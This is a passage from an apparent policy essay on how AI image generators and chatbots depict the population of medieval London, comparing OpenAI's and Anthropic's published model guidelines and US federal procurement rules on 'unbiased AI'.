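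Someone who thinks omission is twice as bad and someone who thinks it is eight times as bad should therefore depict the street the same way. No value of r justifies a share above 13 per cent, so concern about omission can't justify an even spread of races in medieval London. The probabilities assigned to the estimates matter more than r. If the 13 per cent estimate had a 40 per cent chance of being right, it would be the best choice whenever omission was more than one and a half times as bad.

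This method picks a single share, so it suits someone who has to commit to one figure. It also assumes that such different kinds of harm can be measured on one scale, which some people would reject.

### What a default picture asserts, and who decides

Whether a generated image counts as a historical claim depends on the request and on how the image is used. Someone who asks who lived in medieval London and gets a picture in reply will reasonably treat it as an answer. A user who types "a medieval street" and gets 20 white faces has not asserted anything about medieval demography, and neither has the software in the way a historian would. The same image could be presented as fact in a lesson or used as decoration on a restaurant menu.

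How companies describe their products affects which standard their generators should meet. In 2024 Raghavan called Gemini "a creativity and productivity tool" that might not always be reliable. Google DeepMind's more recent model cards advertise "historically accurate scenes". A company that advertises accuracy has more difficulty treating its generator's default images as mere illustration.

Someone also has to choose the reference distribution, and consulting specialists only partly solves that problem. Abulafia thinks political obsessions have corrupted some of the research, while Kim worries about a profession that stays silent. Each distrusts a part of the field that the other might consult. If nobody publishes a reference distribution, complaints tend to determine the choice. Baum and Villasenor quote the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri, who compared developers' fixes to "whack-a-mole"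 because each one targeted whatever had attracted the most attention.

Publishing the shares and weights would not end the dispute, but it would let Abulafia and Redfern criticise the same numbers. It would also separate two decisions that are easy to confuse. Historians are best placed to judge which shares are credible, but how bad each kind of error would be is partly a moral question, on which they have no more authority than teachers or parents.

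### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The Spec leans towards following the user. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. It also recommends expressing uncertainty to limit the damage from mistakes.

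*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists many of the rules with their levels of authority. The rule to assume an objective point of view is "user-level", meaning it is a default that users can set aside. Under other rules, the model should state its assumptions and ask for clarification when appropriate. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, users and developers can override most of the Model Spec.

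For London, these rules would favour a hedged answer to a plain question and a mixed crowd for the school play. They also support asking the teacher which street to show. But they don't explain how to turn "objective" into a number of people, so two generators could both follow the Spec and draw quite different streets.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that it relies more on principles than on rigid rules and that Anthropic uses it directly in training. Under the constitution, Claude should convey exactly as much confidence as it has. The honesty rules cover sincere assertions, not fiction or role-play that both sides understand as such. The constitution also treats needless refusals and caveats as having real drawbacks.

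The distinction between sincere and performed statements fits the school play and the lesson well. It helps less with an unexplained request for a medieval street, where it is unclear whether the user wants a sincere statement or a performed one. Like OpenAI, Anthropic leaves the choice of population shares to judgement.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order on federal AI purchases. It opens by citing a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally encode partisan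 or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

Despite that opening example, the order covers only language models, which it defines by their ability to generate "natural-language responses". A system that both writes and draws may fall within the definition, but a dedicated image generator does not. The order also doesn't cover private use, so it wouldn't apply to the teacher's tool unless a federal agency were buying it.

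The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) turned the order into purchasing guidance. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents about each model. They may also ask for the standing instructions on what a model should do when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Those instructions would be very useful in the case of London. For image tools, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request. The guidance lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

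Agencies have since written their own versions. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) repeats the phrase "historical accuracy" in its definitions, but its contract clause requires factual, grounded outputs "with documented limitations". Vendors must also list the subjects on which their systems are less reliable. The clause applies to AI systems as well as language models, so it could cover an image generator. A vendor could then list the ancestry of medieval populations as one of those subjects.

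The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, changed its wording more often. Its March 2026 draft required "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* argued that the draft's demand for unbiased AI was in tension with its requirement of truthfulness. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft made compliance mandatory and kept "historical accuracy", but no longer named diversity, equity and inclusion as a forbidden dogma.

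The final clause is milder. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, and that the word "historical" has gone. The clause also drops the ban on embedding ideological judgements but keeps the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. The government may run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow.

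A day later, the Pentagon issued guidance based on the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory, though buyers can adapt the standard contract language to each purchase. A company that sells the same chatbot to several agencies could therefore have to meet different versions of the rule.

### London in 1350 under the US rules

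If a federal museum bought a chatbot and a visitor asked it whether Africans lived in London in 1350, the order's wording would work fairly well. Only a hedged answer would comply, because a flat "no" and a claim that the city was as diverse as it is today would both hide the gaps in the evidence.

Much still depends on what counts as "reliable". An official who agrees with Abulafia could treat the skull study as unreliable and expect the chatbot to mention only that records are scarce. One persuaded by Redfern and colleagues could expect it to give their figure of 11.7 per cent. Both would want the chatbot to acknowledge uncertainty, but visitors would get very different ideas of the range.

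If the visitor asks for a picture instead, the wording barely constrains the result, because under every estimate a crowd of 20 could include no one of African ancestry or one such person. The order has no test for a set of pictures. Even the 0.2 per cent estimate implies about 40 people of African ancestry across a thousand crowds of 20, but an official who checked a thousand all-white crowds one at a time would find no fault. A street scene also cannot acknowledge uncertainty without a caption.

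The neutrality principle could also discourage developers from correcting a model. Suppose a developer finds that its model never draws Londoners of African ancestry and adjusts it to show 2 per cent. An official could challenge the adjustment because the White House order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the practices it objects to. The developer could reply that its judgement was factual, not ideological. It could also disclose the shares and weights, since the order lets vendors meet the principle by publishing documents such as a model's standing instructions.

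The old default would probably not face such a challenge, because nobody intended it. An official who relied only on the neutrality principle would therefore question a developer who moved the model closer to the evidence, but not one who left it unchanged. The final General Services Administration clause reduces this risk by dropping the ban on ideological judgements, but some risk remains because the government has the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content".
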